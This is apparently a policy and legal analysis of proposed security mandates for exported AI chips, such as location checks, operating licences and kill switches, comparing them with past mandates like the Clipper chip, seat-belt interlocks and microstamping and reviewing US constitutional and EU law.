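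Kehl and colleagues call this the final blow to Clipper. It was embarrassing, but it did not expose any honest user's calls, and a longer checksum would have made the trick far harder. Clipper's bigger problem was that hardly anyone outside the government wanted to buy it.

### Key recovery in exchange for exports

The Clinton administration then tried to get key escrow into software, with certified private companies holding the keys. By 1996 the phrase "key escrow" had become so unpopular that supporters began to say "key recovery", which meant "essentially the same thing", according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2005).

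This time the government offered looser export rules in return for cooperation. American law treated encryption as a munition, and companies could seldom export products with keys longer than 40 bits. In October 1996 the administration said that, from January 1997, companies that promised to develop key recovery could export products with 56-bit keys for two years. This was a real concession, because a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit one. Eleven companies led by IBM formed an alliance to work on the technology.

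The bargain closely resembled the one CNAS and Tao Burga have proposed for AI chips, in which makers would get easier exports in return for adding a security feature. It attracted some companies at first, but it depended on foreign customers accepting the feature, and their governments did not support it. In 1997 the OECD declined to recommend key recovery, and the European Commission rejected it as bad for privacy and growth and probably ineffective. A group of leading cryptographers, including Blaze, concluded that key recovery systems were inherently less secure, more costly and harder to use than those without it. Strong encryption without key recovery was also available abroad, some of it free. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, forecast that the export limits would cost the American economy $35 billion to $95 billion over five years.

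The reward for committing to key recovery, permission to export 56-bit encryption, also lost its value. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, showed that a machine costing less than $250,000 could find a 56-bit key in under three days. The Clinton administration dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products that September. A year later it announced that it would end almost all limits on exports of retail encryption, and it issued the new rules in January 2000.

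Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed about a dozen people involved in the policy to find out why it failed. They considered the spread of cryptographic knowledge, court cases and disagreement in Congress, but concluded that industry's warnings about lost global growth were decisive. The sample was small, and some interviewees had reputations to defend. But the order of events supports the conclusion, because the government made gradual concessions on exports, where the companies had the most money at stake.

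### Location checks and the Clipper comparison

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* uses the example of the Clipper chip to argue that a back door in an AI chip would invite hackers and that its mere existence would make customers distrust the product. It accepts optional software that the user controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone.

The CAIS Action Fund replies that a location check, unlike Clipper, needs only a software update rather than a special chip and cannot read the customer's data. It adds that companies would run the check openly and tell the government only about confirmed diversions, whereas Clipper was a secret government design.

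The point about data is the strongest. A thief who stole Clipper's stored keys could have listened to private calls, but a server that checks an AI chip's location needs only a public key. A stolen record of chip locations would also reveal much less than the contents of phone calls. The hardware point is also fair, and it means a location check avoids Clipper's extra cost and dependence on one supplier.

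The claim about company control is out of date because it describes the 2025 version of the Chip Security Act. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment would let the Commerce Department keep its own record of every covered chip's location and user. The act would also be compulsory, unlike Clipper. Companies would have to run a location check to export their chips, whereas the software that Nvidia finds acceptable is "optional".

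Blaze found a way for a Clipper device's own user to evade the police, and smugglers would likewise want to evade a location check. Neither side makes much of this finding. Critics instead cite Clipper to warn that outsiders will break in. The CAIS Action Fund reassures customers that the chip's owner would control the software, but that control would worry an enforcement officer.

An operating licence is closer to Clipper because every chip would depend on a secret held by someone else. Theft or loss of the issuer's signing key would do great damage, though the key would not reveal what a chip was computing. A remote kill switch would be even more dangerous, since anyone who stole its key could turn off data centres immediately.

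Transformer reports that Nvidia sees tracking and back doors as the same commercial problem, because either could make it lose the trust of foreign customers. If Jarvis and Martin are right, this kind of argument defeated key escrow. The argument is weaker today because foreign companies have few good substitutes for Nvidia's chips, whereas in 1997 they could replace American encryption with a free download.

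### The seat-belt interlock

Unlike the Clipper chip, which opponents could decline to buy, the seat-belt interlock was imposed on American drivers. It stopped a new car from starting until the people in the front had buckled up.

The seat-belt interlock, which Ford in particular had promoted, was a compromise between regulators who wanted automatic protection such as airbags and carmakers who wanted more time. Sensors in the front seats detected a person's weight, and a circuit kept the engine from starting until that person fastened their belt. For cars built from August 1973, makers could install either automatic protection or belts with an interlock, and nearly all chose the interlock.

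The seat-belt interlock increased belt use at first. In early observations, drivers wore belts in nearly 60 per cent of cars with the interlock, compared with under 30 per cent of cars from the year before, which had only a buzzer and a warning light. But the sensors could not distinguish a passenger from a bag of groceries or a dog. Faulty sensors left drivers stranded, and many owners disconnected the system or fastened the belt behind them and sat on it.

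Drivers complained to Congress, which voted by large majorities to abolish the seat-belt interlock requirement. President Ford signed the law in October 1974, 14 months after the first interlocks became compulsory. The law also barred regulators from requiring a warning buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. Congress has since loosened some of these restrictions, but regulators still cannot require an interlock.

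The seat belt interlock suggests that good engineering is not enough to sustain a mandate. The technology was fairly crude, but it roughly doubled belt use and could have saved many lives. Congress ended the requirement because it inconvenienced millions of voters several times a day. It might have lasted longer if the device had limited the car's speed or sounded a persistent alarm instead of preventing the car from starting. IAPS suggests that an AI chip that fails a location check should lose some capability instead of shutting down, which would avoid the same mistake.

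### Detecting impaired drivers

In the infrastructure law of November 2021, Congress returned to the idea of a car that can stop a person from driving it. It told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require new cars to have technology that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. The technology must be passive, so the driver should not have to blow into a tube. It could measure alcohol in the air or through the skin, or detect signs of impairment in the driver's eyes and steering. Crashes involving drunk drivers killed 12,429 people in 2023.

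The law set a deadline of November 2024 for the final rule, with a possible extension of up to three years. NHTSA asked for public comments in January 2024 and received more than 3,000. According to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), NHTSA had still not proposed a rule by late October 2026. Carmakers get at least two years to comply after a final rule, so a rule issued at the latest deadline, November 2027, would not apply to new cars before November 2029.

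The main reason for the delay is that the technology is not accurate enough. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, found that no car in production could passively measure whether a driver was over the legal limit, although the agency had been developing sensors with carmakers since 2008. The report called the error rate near the limit "unacceptably high" and warned that a system that was 99.9 per cent accurate could make millions or tens of millions of mistakes a year.

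That estimate looks low. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, so one mistake in every thousand trips would be 227 million mistakes. Drunk driving is much rarer than sober driving, and NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes in 2020. If the system caught almost all of them and wrongly stopped one sober driver in a thousand, nearly two-thirds of the drivers it stopped would be sober. A maker could set the system to stop fewer sober drivers, but the system would then miss more drunk ones.

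The agency also needs a test that carmakers can use to check in advance whether a model will pass. It has built a prototype machine that simulates a drunk person's breath, but it has no production cars with suitable sensors to try it on. It has not settled what a car should do if it detects an impaired driver while moving, since stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash.

Besides the problems with the technology, NHTSA has lost staff and fallen behind on its rules. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that the agency's staff fell from 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026. Of the 22 rules that Congress ordered between 2012 and 2015, NHTSA had finished six by 2022, all late.

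Opponents call the technology a kill switch. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida said the law would let the government control people's cars. The law does not give the government that power, and a car could determine whether a driver is impaired without sending data to anyone. Representative Thomas Massie made a better argument, that a car deciding on its own could still wrongly judge a driver to be impaired. The House rejected Massie's attempt to remove the law's funding by 268 votes to 164 in January 2026, according to The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*. The law therefore remains in force, but carmakers do not have to do anything yet.

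False alarms would matter for AI chips too, and how much would depend on their consequences. If a weekly location check wrongly failed one chip in a thousand, the owner of 10,000 chips would have ten failures to explain each week. That would be tolerable, especially if the chips passed a second test. But if wrongly refused operating licences shut down those ten chips, the shutdown could interrupt a training run worth millions of dollars, because the chips in a large cluster work synchronously.

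### Microstamped handguns

California's microstamping law failed because gun makers found a cheaper way to comply. The state passed it in 2007 to help police trace guns from cartridge cases left at crime scenes. Tiny characters engraved inside a pistol, usually on the tip of the firing pin, would stamp its make, model and serial number into the case when the gun was fired.

California's microstamping requirement covered only new models of semi-automatic pistol. Dealers in the state can generally sell only handgun models on a state list of approved guns, and from 2010 new pistols would need microstamping to be added to it. The requirement could not start until the state certified that patents did not restrict the technology. The inventor planned to let the patent lapse, but the Calguns Foundation, a gun-rights group, paid a $555 fee to keep it in force. The state did not issue the certification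 until May 2013.

Gun makers said that microstamping was unreliable and that a criminal could file down or replace the firing pin. They had some evidence for the first claim, since researchers at the University of California, Davis, had found in 2008 that the marks were easy to read from some guns and poor from others. But the makers had little reason to solve the problem. Models already on California's list of approved handguns could stay there without the feature, so Smith & Wesson, Ruger and others kept selling older pistols and submitted no microstamped ones. As a result, California buyers went without new designs and police got no microstamped cartridge cases.

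The stand-off lasted ten years, until a federal judge blocked the requirement in March 2023. The state did not appeal that part of the ruling and began adding new pistols to the list. That September, California passed another microstamping law, which would apply to dealers' sales of semi-automatic pistols from 2028, but only if the state found the technology viable. The new law dropped the old exemption for approved models.

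If a chip law exempted existing models, Nvidia could also avoid the mandate by selling only those models, but this would be much more expensive for Nvidia than for a pistol maker. A pistol designed in 2005 still sells well, while a data-centre chip looks outdated after two or three years. If Nvidia held out for ten years, it would lose most of its business to competitors that complied. The Chip Security Act avoids this problem by applying to every new export, regardless of the chip's age.

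### Gun-blocking 3D printers

New York and California passed laws in 2026 that would require 3D printers to block the printing of guns. Before it started printing, the printer would compare each design with a list of known gun parts or use software to recognise gun parts. Thubron, in *California passes bill requiring gun-blocking software in 3D printers*, cites figures from the campaign group Everytown showing that the number of 3D-printed guns recovered by police in 20 American cities rose nearly tenfold or more over five years.

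Gun parts are hard to recognise because many look like ordinary machine parts. A user can also change a design slightly, print it in pieces, or replace the printer's software, which for many models is open source. EFF argues that anyone determined to print a gun will get around the block, leaving law-abiding people to put up with the monitoring.

New York's governor signed its law in May 2026. *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*, as published by Public.Law, gives a working group of experts a year to recommend standards. The state then has nine months to write the rules, but it does not have to write any if the group decides that blocking is not feasible.

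California's bill was much stricter when it passed the state Assembly. That version would have banned sales of non-compliant printers from March 2029, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and made it a crime to disable the blocking software to make guns. The version the governor signed in September 2026 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047*, 2026) has no fines or new crime, and it leaves the start date to ASTM International, a private standards body.

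From July 2027, California must check every three months whether ASTM has published a standard showing that blocking gun printing is feasible. If it has, the state gets two years to write its requirements, and the sales ban starts a year after that. If ASTM published in mid-2027 and the state took the full two years, the ban would begin in mid-2030. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the state can stop checking, and the ban may never start. *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026) notes that manufacturers don't have to do anything for now. *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that printers people already own are exempt.

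The two printer laws have stalled by design. Their sponsors could claim a victory without forcing companies to install something that might not work, which is more sensible than setting a fixed deadline for a product that hasn't been invented. But California has given the printer industry a reason to prevent a standard from being set. The Chip Security Act sets a firmer deadline for its first round of checks, but its later, stronger mechanisms look more like the printer laws because Commerce could decide not to require them.

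AI chips are easier to control than 3D printers in one important respect. A hobbyist can build a printer from common parts and replace its firmware, but can't do either with a modern Nvidia GPU.

### Causes of failure

The table lists the main causes and how far each applies to AI chips. It leaves out the lack of legal authority that stopped the broadcast flag, a copy-protection feature for digital televisions.

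| Cause | Mandates or proposals it hurt | Location check | Operating licence | Kill switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immature technology | Impaired-driver detection, microstamping, printer blocking | Slight: it works, but not yet proven against smugglers | Serious for hardened versions | Moderate: easy to build, hard to secure |
| Works against its owner | Clipper, key recovery, interlock, printer blocking | Mainly for smugglers | For every owner | For every owner |
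| Single supplier or patent | Clipper, microstamping | Slight: makers can choose their own method | Moderate if one body issues all licences | Moderate if one body holds the key |
| Easy substitutes | Clipper, key recovery, microstamping, printer blocking | Slight outside China for now | Slight now, but buyers would look harder | Slight now, but buyers would look hardest |
| Lack of public consent | Clipper, interlock, impaired-driver detection | Slight | Moderate | Serious |

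Immature technology mostly delays a mandate and seldom defeats it by itself, though the delay gives opponents time to organise and legislators time to lose interest. The technology for airbags and emergency-call location was also immature, but both mandates survived because regulators kept extending the deadlines and enough people wanted the result.

A mandate is much more likely to fail if the component works against its owner, particularly if the owner can buy something else. Clipper and key recovery failed for both reasons. The interlock's owners had almost no alternative, but there were millions of them and they could vote. The buyers of AI chips are a few thousand companies, many of them foreign, so a revolt by American voters is unlikely. Opposition would instead take the form of lobbying by cloud companies or a foreign government telling its data centres to buy elsewhere.

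Public opinion could still matter, because the phrase "kill switch" has already caused trouble for a car feature that nobody outside the car would control. A kill switch for AI chips really would let outsiders shut them down. Supporters of location checks therefore have good reason to keep their proposal separate from kill switches, and the drafts of the Chip Security Act have so far helped them do it. Foster's plan for operating licences would make this harder, since refusing to renew a chip's licence would eventually disable it.

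A licence would be easier to accept if it lasted for months, giving the owner time to correct a mistake, and if a refusal slowed the chip before stopping it. Either change would also let a smuggler get more use out of a stolen chip.

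## Legal limits on a United States mandate

In May 2005 a court struck down a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rule requiring digital televisions to include the broadcast flag, a copy-protection feature, eight weeks before manufacturers had to comply. The technology existed and the FCC had asked for public comments, but Congress had never given the agency power to regulate what the feature did. A company challenging a mandate for AI chips would probably argue first that Congress had not authorized it, and then add constitutional claims.

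In court, the government could most easily defend a requirement for a location check on exported chips. The same check on chips sold in the United States would be harder to defend, and an operating licence for every AI chip would be the hardest. No court has ruled on a required component in an AI chip, so any prediction has to rely on cases about other things, including trucks, raisins and fishing boats.

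### The broadcast flag

The broadcast flag was a short digital code inside a television broadcast. A receiver that recognised it would show the programme but stop the viewer from redistributing it, for example over the internet. Film studios and broadcasters wanted the FCC to make this feature compulsory, warning that valuable programmes would otherwise move to pay television. The FCC received thousands of comments, many of them hostile, but issued the rule in November 2003. It covered any device made on or after 1 July 2005 that could receive digital broadcasts, including televisions and computers.

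The FCC could not point to a statute that mentioned such a power. It relied on "ancillary" jurisdiction, an implied power to regulate things that Congress has not specifically assigned to it. Under *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, the agency can use this power only if the subject falls within its general field, communication by wire or radio, and the rule helps it carry out a duty that Congress has given it. The FCC admitted that it had never used the power on equipment makers in this way, and one commissioner who supported the rule had doubts about the agency's jurisdiction.

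Nine library and consumer groups sued. To show that the rule would harm them, they cited a university library in North Carolina that put clips from a Spanish-language television show online for a professor's students. The flag would probably have blocked the clips.

The court ruled against the FCC because the agency could regulate a television only while it was receiving a broadcast, and the flag did nothing until the broadcast was over. The court also looked at two laws in which Congress had given the FCC limited power over receivers. While drafting the 1962 act on UHF tuners, Congress had deleted a clause that would have let the agency set "minimum performance standards" for all televisions. In 1982 it let the FCC require home electronics to resist radio interference. Congress would have had little reason to pass either law if the FCC could already regulate receivers as it liked.

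The broadcasters' association said it would ask Congress to authorise the flag, according to TV Technology's *Appeals Court Strikes Down Broadcast Flag*. Congress never authorised it, and the FCC deleted the rule in 2011. The agency had been able to require UHF and digital tuners in the same product, televisions, because a statute covered tuners.

### Major questions and the end of deference

The Supreme Court has since made it harder for agencies to find new powers in old statutes. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before making a decision of great economic and political significance. The Court explained the doctrine most fully in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not rely on a little-used section of the Clean Air Act to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal.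 The majority was suspicious because the agency was claiming an unfamiliar power under an old law and Congress had repeatedly declined to pass similar schemes.

An operating licence for every AI chip would attract the same suspicion if an agency imposed it without a new law. It would give officials control over equipment on which American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars, and no agency has ever claimed such a power. Foster's plan to introduce a bill suggests that even supporters think a new law is necessary. The government could call a location check a minor technical standard because it costs far less. Chipmakers would answer that the requirement is still major because it would keep every chip without the check off the market.

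It is unclear whether the major questions doctrine applies to rules on exported chips. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had never used it in national security or foreign policy cases. But three justices relied on it in the tariff ruling of February 2026, which concerned a statute about foreign threats. An exporter could cite those justices, but the argument might not help because ECRA explicitly grants authority over exports.

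The other change came in June 2024, when the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Under *Chevron*, judges had for 40 years accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they must still respect choices that Congress clearly left to the agency.

This makes the wording of a chip law more important. If Congress told the Commerce Department to require "an appropriate way of verifying a chip's location", the department could still choose the method. If Congress told it only to promote "the secure use of computing equipment", a judge would decide independently whether those words let the department require a component, and would probably say no. The broadcast flag would have failed under either approach. The 2005 court refused to defer to the FCC because courts deferred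 to agencies only on subjects Congress had put in their charge.

### Court review of export rules

Export controls are largely exempt from these rules. *50 U.S.C. § 4821* excludes most of the Commerce Department's work under ECRA from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules and people challenge them. BIS usually does not have to invite comments before it issues a rule, and an exporter cannot ask a judge to cancel the rule as arbitrary. The president must notify two congressional committees of proposed changes and explain them, but the section gives the committees no veto.

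The exemption also weakens the effect of *Loper Bright*. The Supreme Court based that decision mainly on an instruction to judges in the Administrative Procedure Act, and ECRA's exemption covers the section containing that instruction. An exporter could argue that judges have the same duty under the Constitution, but that argument would be harder to win.

Exporters can still argue that BIS acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers. Changji Esquel, a spinning mill in Xinjiang, made this argument after the Commerce Department barred it from receiving American exports in 2020 over alleged forced labour, which the company denied. ECRA requires the department to list foreign parties that pose threats such as weapons proliferation and terrorism, and mentions human rights only in a different paragraph, so the company argued that the department could not list it for human rights abuses.

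Katsas (2022) rejected the argument for the appeals court in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*. A catch-all clause in ECRA lets the department take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit, and nothing prohibited the listing. To win, the company had to show that the department had plainly broken a clear and specific command, not just misread the statute. Katsas repeated an earlier judge's comparison of such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football. The Supreme Court used the same comparison in 2025, a year after it ended deference to agencies in other cases.

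FedEx lost a similar case in the same court in July 2022, 11 days before the Changji Esquel ruling. FedEx objected that the Commerce Department could hold it liable for helping to export a forbidden item even if the company did not know what was in the package. Justia's *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2022) notes that the court relied partly on deference to the executive on national security.

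Nvidia would face the same standard if it challenged a location check that BIS had attached to an export licence. An argument that BIS lacked authority would have almost no chance of succeeding, because ECRA does not forbid such a condition and the Chip Security Act would expressly call for a way to verify where chips have gone.

Courts would at least hear a constitutional claim, because they assume that Congress does not mean to block such claims unless it says so very clearly. FedEx also argued that the export rules deprived it of liberty and property. The trial judge considered this argument but found that purely economic burdens did not affect a fundamental right (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*).

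### The legal basis for a domestic mandate

ECRA's catch-all clause probably doesn't give BIS the power to require location checks on domestic chips too. BIS could argue that a check that starts at the border starts too late, because a smuggler can buy chips from an American reseller. That is a sensible reason for a new law. In the Changji Esquel case, however, the clause gave the Commerce Department another reason to use a power over exports that it plainly had. BIS would now be using the clause to control domestic sales, much as the FCC tried to control televisions after the broadcast had ended. The argument would be even weaker if the Chip Security Act passed with its exclusion of domestic chips.

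Ordinary safety laws do not provide the missing authority. Federal agencies can set standards for cars and for products that people use at home, but a data-centre GPU is neither. The FCC's power over radio interference could justify requiring extra shielding on a server, but not requiring the server to report its location. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and LawAI includes its powers among the more promising existing tools for overseeing AI. The FTC might punish a company for falsely advertising a chip as tamper-resistant. To require tamper resistance, it would probably have to show that selling an ordinary chip causes substantial injury to consumers. That would be hard because the harm from smuggling or a misused AI model is so far removed from the sale.

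The Defense Production Act and emergency powers have the limits described earlier. LawAI's short answer was that existing laws together could not support a comprehensive system for tracking and licensing AI hardware and models. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) likewise concluded that agencies would need new legislation to license AI models.

Congress could pass that legislation. The Constitution lets it regulate trade with other countries and between states, which plainly covers a national market in chips. Congress could leave the technical details to an agency as long as it gave the agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its choices, a lenient test that the Supreme Court applied again in 2025. A domestic mandate would be safest from legal challenge if the statute named the products it covered and the capability they must have, and said whether the agency could later demand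 more.

Congress would also have to decide how much court review to allow. If it put the domestic mandate in ECRA, ECRA's exemption from ordinary procedure would apply unless Congress said otherwise. Under a separate safety law, the agency would normally have to take comments, consider alternatives and defend its reasons in court. These requirements would slow the mandate down but also make it harder to cancel, as the airbag ruling showed.

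### Location tracking as a search

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and courts usually consider warrantless searches unreasonable. A chip's owner could argue that regular location reports to the government amount to a continuous search. Three appeals courts have considered tracking devices that the government required in trucks, drones and boats.

Federal law has limited truck drivers' hours since 1935, but drivers often falsified their paper logs. In 2012 Congress mandated electronic logging devices that connect to the engine, a requirement that affected about 3.5 million drivers. A court had struck down an earlier rule on electronic recorders because the agency ignored an instruction to prevent companies from using the devices to harass drivers.

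The court upheld the new rule in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. United States Department of Transportation* (Hamilton, 2016). It did not need to decide whether the device's recording was a search, because trucking falls under an exception that allows reasonable warrantless inspections in "pervasively regulated" industries. The rule was also fairly restrained, since the devices record location only at set moments, including once an hour during driving, and only to within about a mile. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in June 2017 (Holland & Knight, 2017).

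Congress also told regulators to develop remote identification for drones. The resulting rule makes most drones broadcast their serial number, their position and the position of their controls during flight. A court upheld the rule in *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson* (Pillard, 2022), mainly because people fly drones in public view. The broadcasts reach only about a mile, and recreational pilots fly for an average of 94 minutes a month. The agency had also dropped an earlier plan to have private companies store the data for it. The court left pilots free to sue later if officials used the signals to track someone.

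By contrast, the court in *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce* (Elrod, 2023) struck down a 2020 rule on charter fishing boats in the Gulf of Mexico. The rule required the boats to send their GPS position to the government at least once an hour, day and night, even when the owner was using the boat for pleasure. The tracker cost $3,000 plus a monthly fee, while a typical owner earned about $26,000 a year. These boats caught only about 0.2 per cent of the Gulf's fish. Their captains already reported their trips, and the government's lawyer could not name one inaccurate report.

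Elrod thought the rule very likely breached the Fourth Amendment but expressly did not decide the question. The court set the rule aside because the fisheries statute did not authorise it and the agency had not properly considered privacy or justified the cost. Congress had ordered the devices in the other two cases, but the government had to rely partly on catch-all clauses to defend the boat trackers. The Commerce Department had won the Changji Esquel case with a catch-all clause, but the tracker rule, unlike the department's action in that case, was not exempt from ordinary court review.

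A location check on exported chips compares well with all three. It has a clear purpose, because it would replace paperwork that smugglers have forged. A chip stays in a data centre, so its location reveals little about anyone's private life. Many of the owners are foreign companies, and the Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a foreign citizen's property in Mexico. An American cloud company with a data centre abroad has a better claim, but it would have accepted the check to export its chips.

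Domestic owners could make a more serious case. The Supreme Court has recognised only four pervasively regulated industries (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards) and added none since 1987. AI chips have no comparable history of inspections. Keeping a permanent government record of every chip's location would also mean storing location data, which the drone rule avoided.

The government could reply that companies have less privacy than individuals and that a weekly check of which country a server is in reveals far less than a boat's hourly positions. This argument would probably succeed, especially if the law limited officials' access to the results. Pillard pointed out that installing a device capable of tracking is not itself a search, so Congress could require the check in every chip and make officials get a court order to see the results. If Congress wanted officials to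 have easier access, it could at least let companies contest a demand before a neutral decision-maker, as the Supreme Court required for hotel guest registers in 2015.

The strength of a Fourth Amendment challenge to an operating licence depends on what the chip must report. An owner could load the licence as a file without revealing to the government where the chip is or how it is being used. Requiring detailed workload reports could expose customers' research and trade secrets, and owners would have their strongest Fourth Amendment claim against such a requirement.

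### Property and shutdowns

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. The usual remedy for a taking is money, so a successful claim would make a mandate expensive without necessarily ending it. No court has decided such a claim about an AI chip.

A chip owner might argue that requiring a safety component is a taking, citing *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982). New York had made landlords let a cable company attach its equipment to their buildings, normally for a payment of $1, and the Supreme Court held that this was a taking even though the equipment took up very little space. But the Court said that states could still make landlords provide smoke detectors and mailboxes, as long as no outsider occupied part of the building. A required chip component seems closer to a smoke detector, because the buyer would own it and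 would have bought the chip with it already inside.

The chipmaker would complain about cost and lost sales. In judging that complaint, courts weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the rule. A rule requiring a cheap location check would almost certainly pass that test, whether the chip was exported or sold at home.

A remote shutdown is more serious, because refusing a licence for 10,000 H100s could make about $250 million of equipment useless. The owner could cite a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court required compensation for raisins that farmers had to set aside for the government. The government had argued that the farmers gave up those raisins in return for being allowed to sell the rest, but the Court rejected this because selling raisins was not a special government benefit. The owner could argue that running chips it had bought was not a special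 benefit either. The government would answer that the owner still had the chips and had known about the licence requirement when it bought them.

An owner's claim to compensation could depend heavily on what the owner knew when buying the chip. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that a company could claim compensation if the government disclosed trade secrets it had promised to protect, but not for secrets the company submitted after Congress had changed the law to allow disclosure. By the same reasoning, a smuggler whose chip stopped working because of a broken licence condition would have almost no claim. An honest owner would have a much better one if a new administration refused renewals that the law had promised. Owners of chips already in use would have the best claim, because they bought them without that condition. The claim is weakest for exports, since courts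 have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries.

The Constitution also generally requires the government to follow fair procedures before it deprives someone of property. Mark and Scher advise regulators who license AI models to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A chip law should do the same and, except in an emergency, give owners notice and a chance to object before a shutdown.

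### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Apple relied on this in 2016 when it resisted the FBI's demand for software to unlock an iPhone. The phone would run only software signed with Apple's key, so Apple would have had to sign it. Apple argued that the order would force it to express a view it rejected. The Electronic Frontier Foundation added that a digital signature is an endorsement, so Apple would be vouching for code it believed was dangerous. The FBI then found another way into the phone, and no court ruled on the First Amendment argument.

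Nvidia could make the same argument about an operating licence, since it has publicly called kill switches dangerous. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment does not cover hardware, and that it is unclear how far it covers software. Their main example is a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged a requirement to get an export licence for Snuffle, an encryption program. Courts treated the program's source code, which people can read, as speech, but the case ended without a binding precedent. Mark and Scher think the courts' reasoning does not extend to object code, the machine-readable form in which firmware reaches a chip.

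The government would have a strong reply to a compelled-speech claim, because a mandate controls what a product does and leaves Nvidia free to criticise the mandate. Carmakers also have to write software to meet safety standards, and judges do not normally treat those standards as compelled speech. In 2006 the Supreme Court held that Congress could make law schools send out notices for military recruiters, because the notices were incidental to a rule requiring equal access for recruiters. Nvidia's signature on firmware mainly lets the chip check that the code is genuine.

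A location check is especially easy to defend because its messages contain only facts, such as the chip's identity and the software it runs. Nvidia would have a more sympathetic case against an operating licence, but it would really be objecting to making the product, and it would probably lose. Selling the chips abroad would make little difference to this argument because Nvidia is an American company, though it could avoid an export condition by not exporting.

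Rules against software that disables a safety component would raise a harder free-speech question, because they could restrict what security researchers publish. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The government could probably defend a similar ban on sharing a working program that removes a chip's location check, but it would have much more difficulty banning an article that explained the flaw the program uses.

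## Mandates and counter-measures by other governments

A chip exported from the United States with an American safety component has to satisfy the laws of the destination country. European law already sets security rules for connected devices, though its drafters wrote them to address hacking rather than export control. China objected to location checks on Nvidia's chips before any American law required them.

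### European and British device-security law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers almost any hardware or software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, including components sold separately. It excludes medical devices, cars and products made solely for national security or defence. The act covers AI chips bought for data centres in the EU and the servers that contain them. The chipmaker AMD tells its customers that the act applies to processors with security features and to servers.

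The maker must assess a product's security risks and then meet the act's listed requirements where they are relevant. The product must go on sale with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws. It must block unauthorised access, collect only the data it needs for its intended purpose and keep its basic functions available after an attack. The maker must also provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Much of this depends on signed firmware and protected keys, so the act gives chipmakers a commercial reason to strengthen the same circuits that attestation uses.

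Makers of most products can declare their own compliance. The act sets stricter rules for "important" products, which it divides into two classes. Makers of class I products can assess themselves only if they follow recognised standards in full, and class II products always need outside approval. Springlex's *Important Products with Digital Elements* (2025) reproduces the official descriptions, which put central processors and custom-designed chips in class I if their security functions also protect things beyond the chip. A processor built only for AI fits the description of a custom-designed chip better than a GPU does, because a GPU can also do other work, such as running climate models.

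Tamper-resistant microprocessors are in class II, so a company that hardened its chip against smugglers might need to have it examined by an outside body before selling it in Europe. The examination would take time, but approval would be independent evidence about the hardening, and nobody has such evidence for AI chips now.

The act is taking effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms. The first warning is due within 24 hours. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Huizenga's amendment would also make Commerce's final rule on chip security mechanisms due in December 2027. Companies that break the main European requirements face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever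 is higher.

Products sold before December 2027 are generally exempt unless someone substantially modifies them after that date, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. A firmware update that added a location check to older chips might count as such a modification if it changed their intended purpose or affected their compliance. Nvidia could avoid the question by releasing the update before that date.

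Two other EU laws matter much less. Since August 2025 the EU has required internet-connected radio equipment, such as phones and wifi routers, to protect networks, personal data and payments. These rules do not cover a server connected only by cable, because it has no radio. A location check that used a satellite receiver or a phone antenna could bring the hardware under them, which is another small reason to prefer the timed ping. Since March 2022 the EU has also required new smartphones to be able to send their position in emergency calls, so it does not object to location features in principle.

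Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, in force since April 2024, applies to connected consumer products. It bans easily guessed default passwords and requires companies to publish a contact for reporting flaws and to state how long they will supply security updates. It does not cover data-centre servers. Ministers can add requirements, but only to protect the products or the people who use them.

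### Components that report to a foreign government

The European act defines an actively exploited flaw as one that somebody has used "without permission of the system owner". Nvidia must therefore report a flaw within a day if hackers use its firmware to break into a German cloud company. It does not have to report the same flaw if the cloud company uses it to disable the location check on its own chips, even though BIS would want to know.

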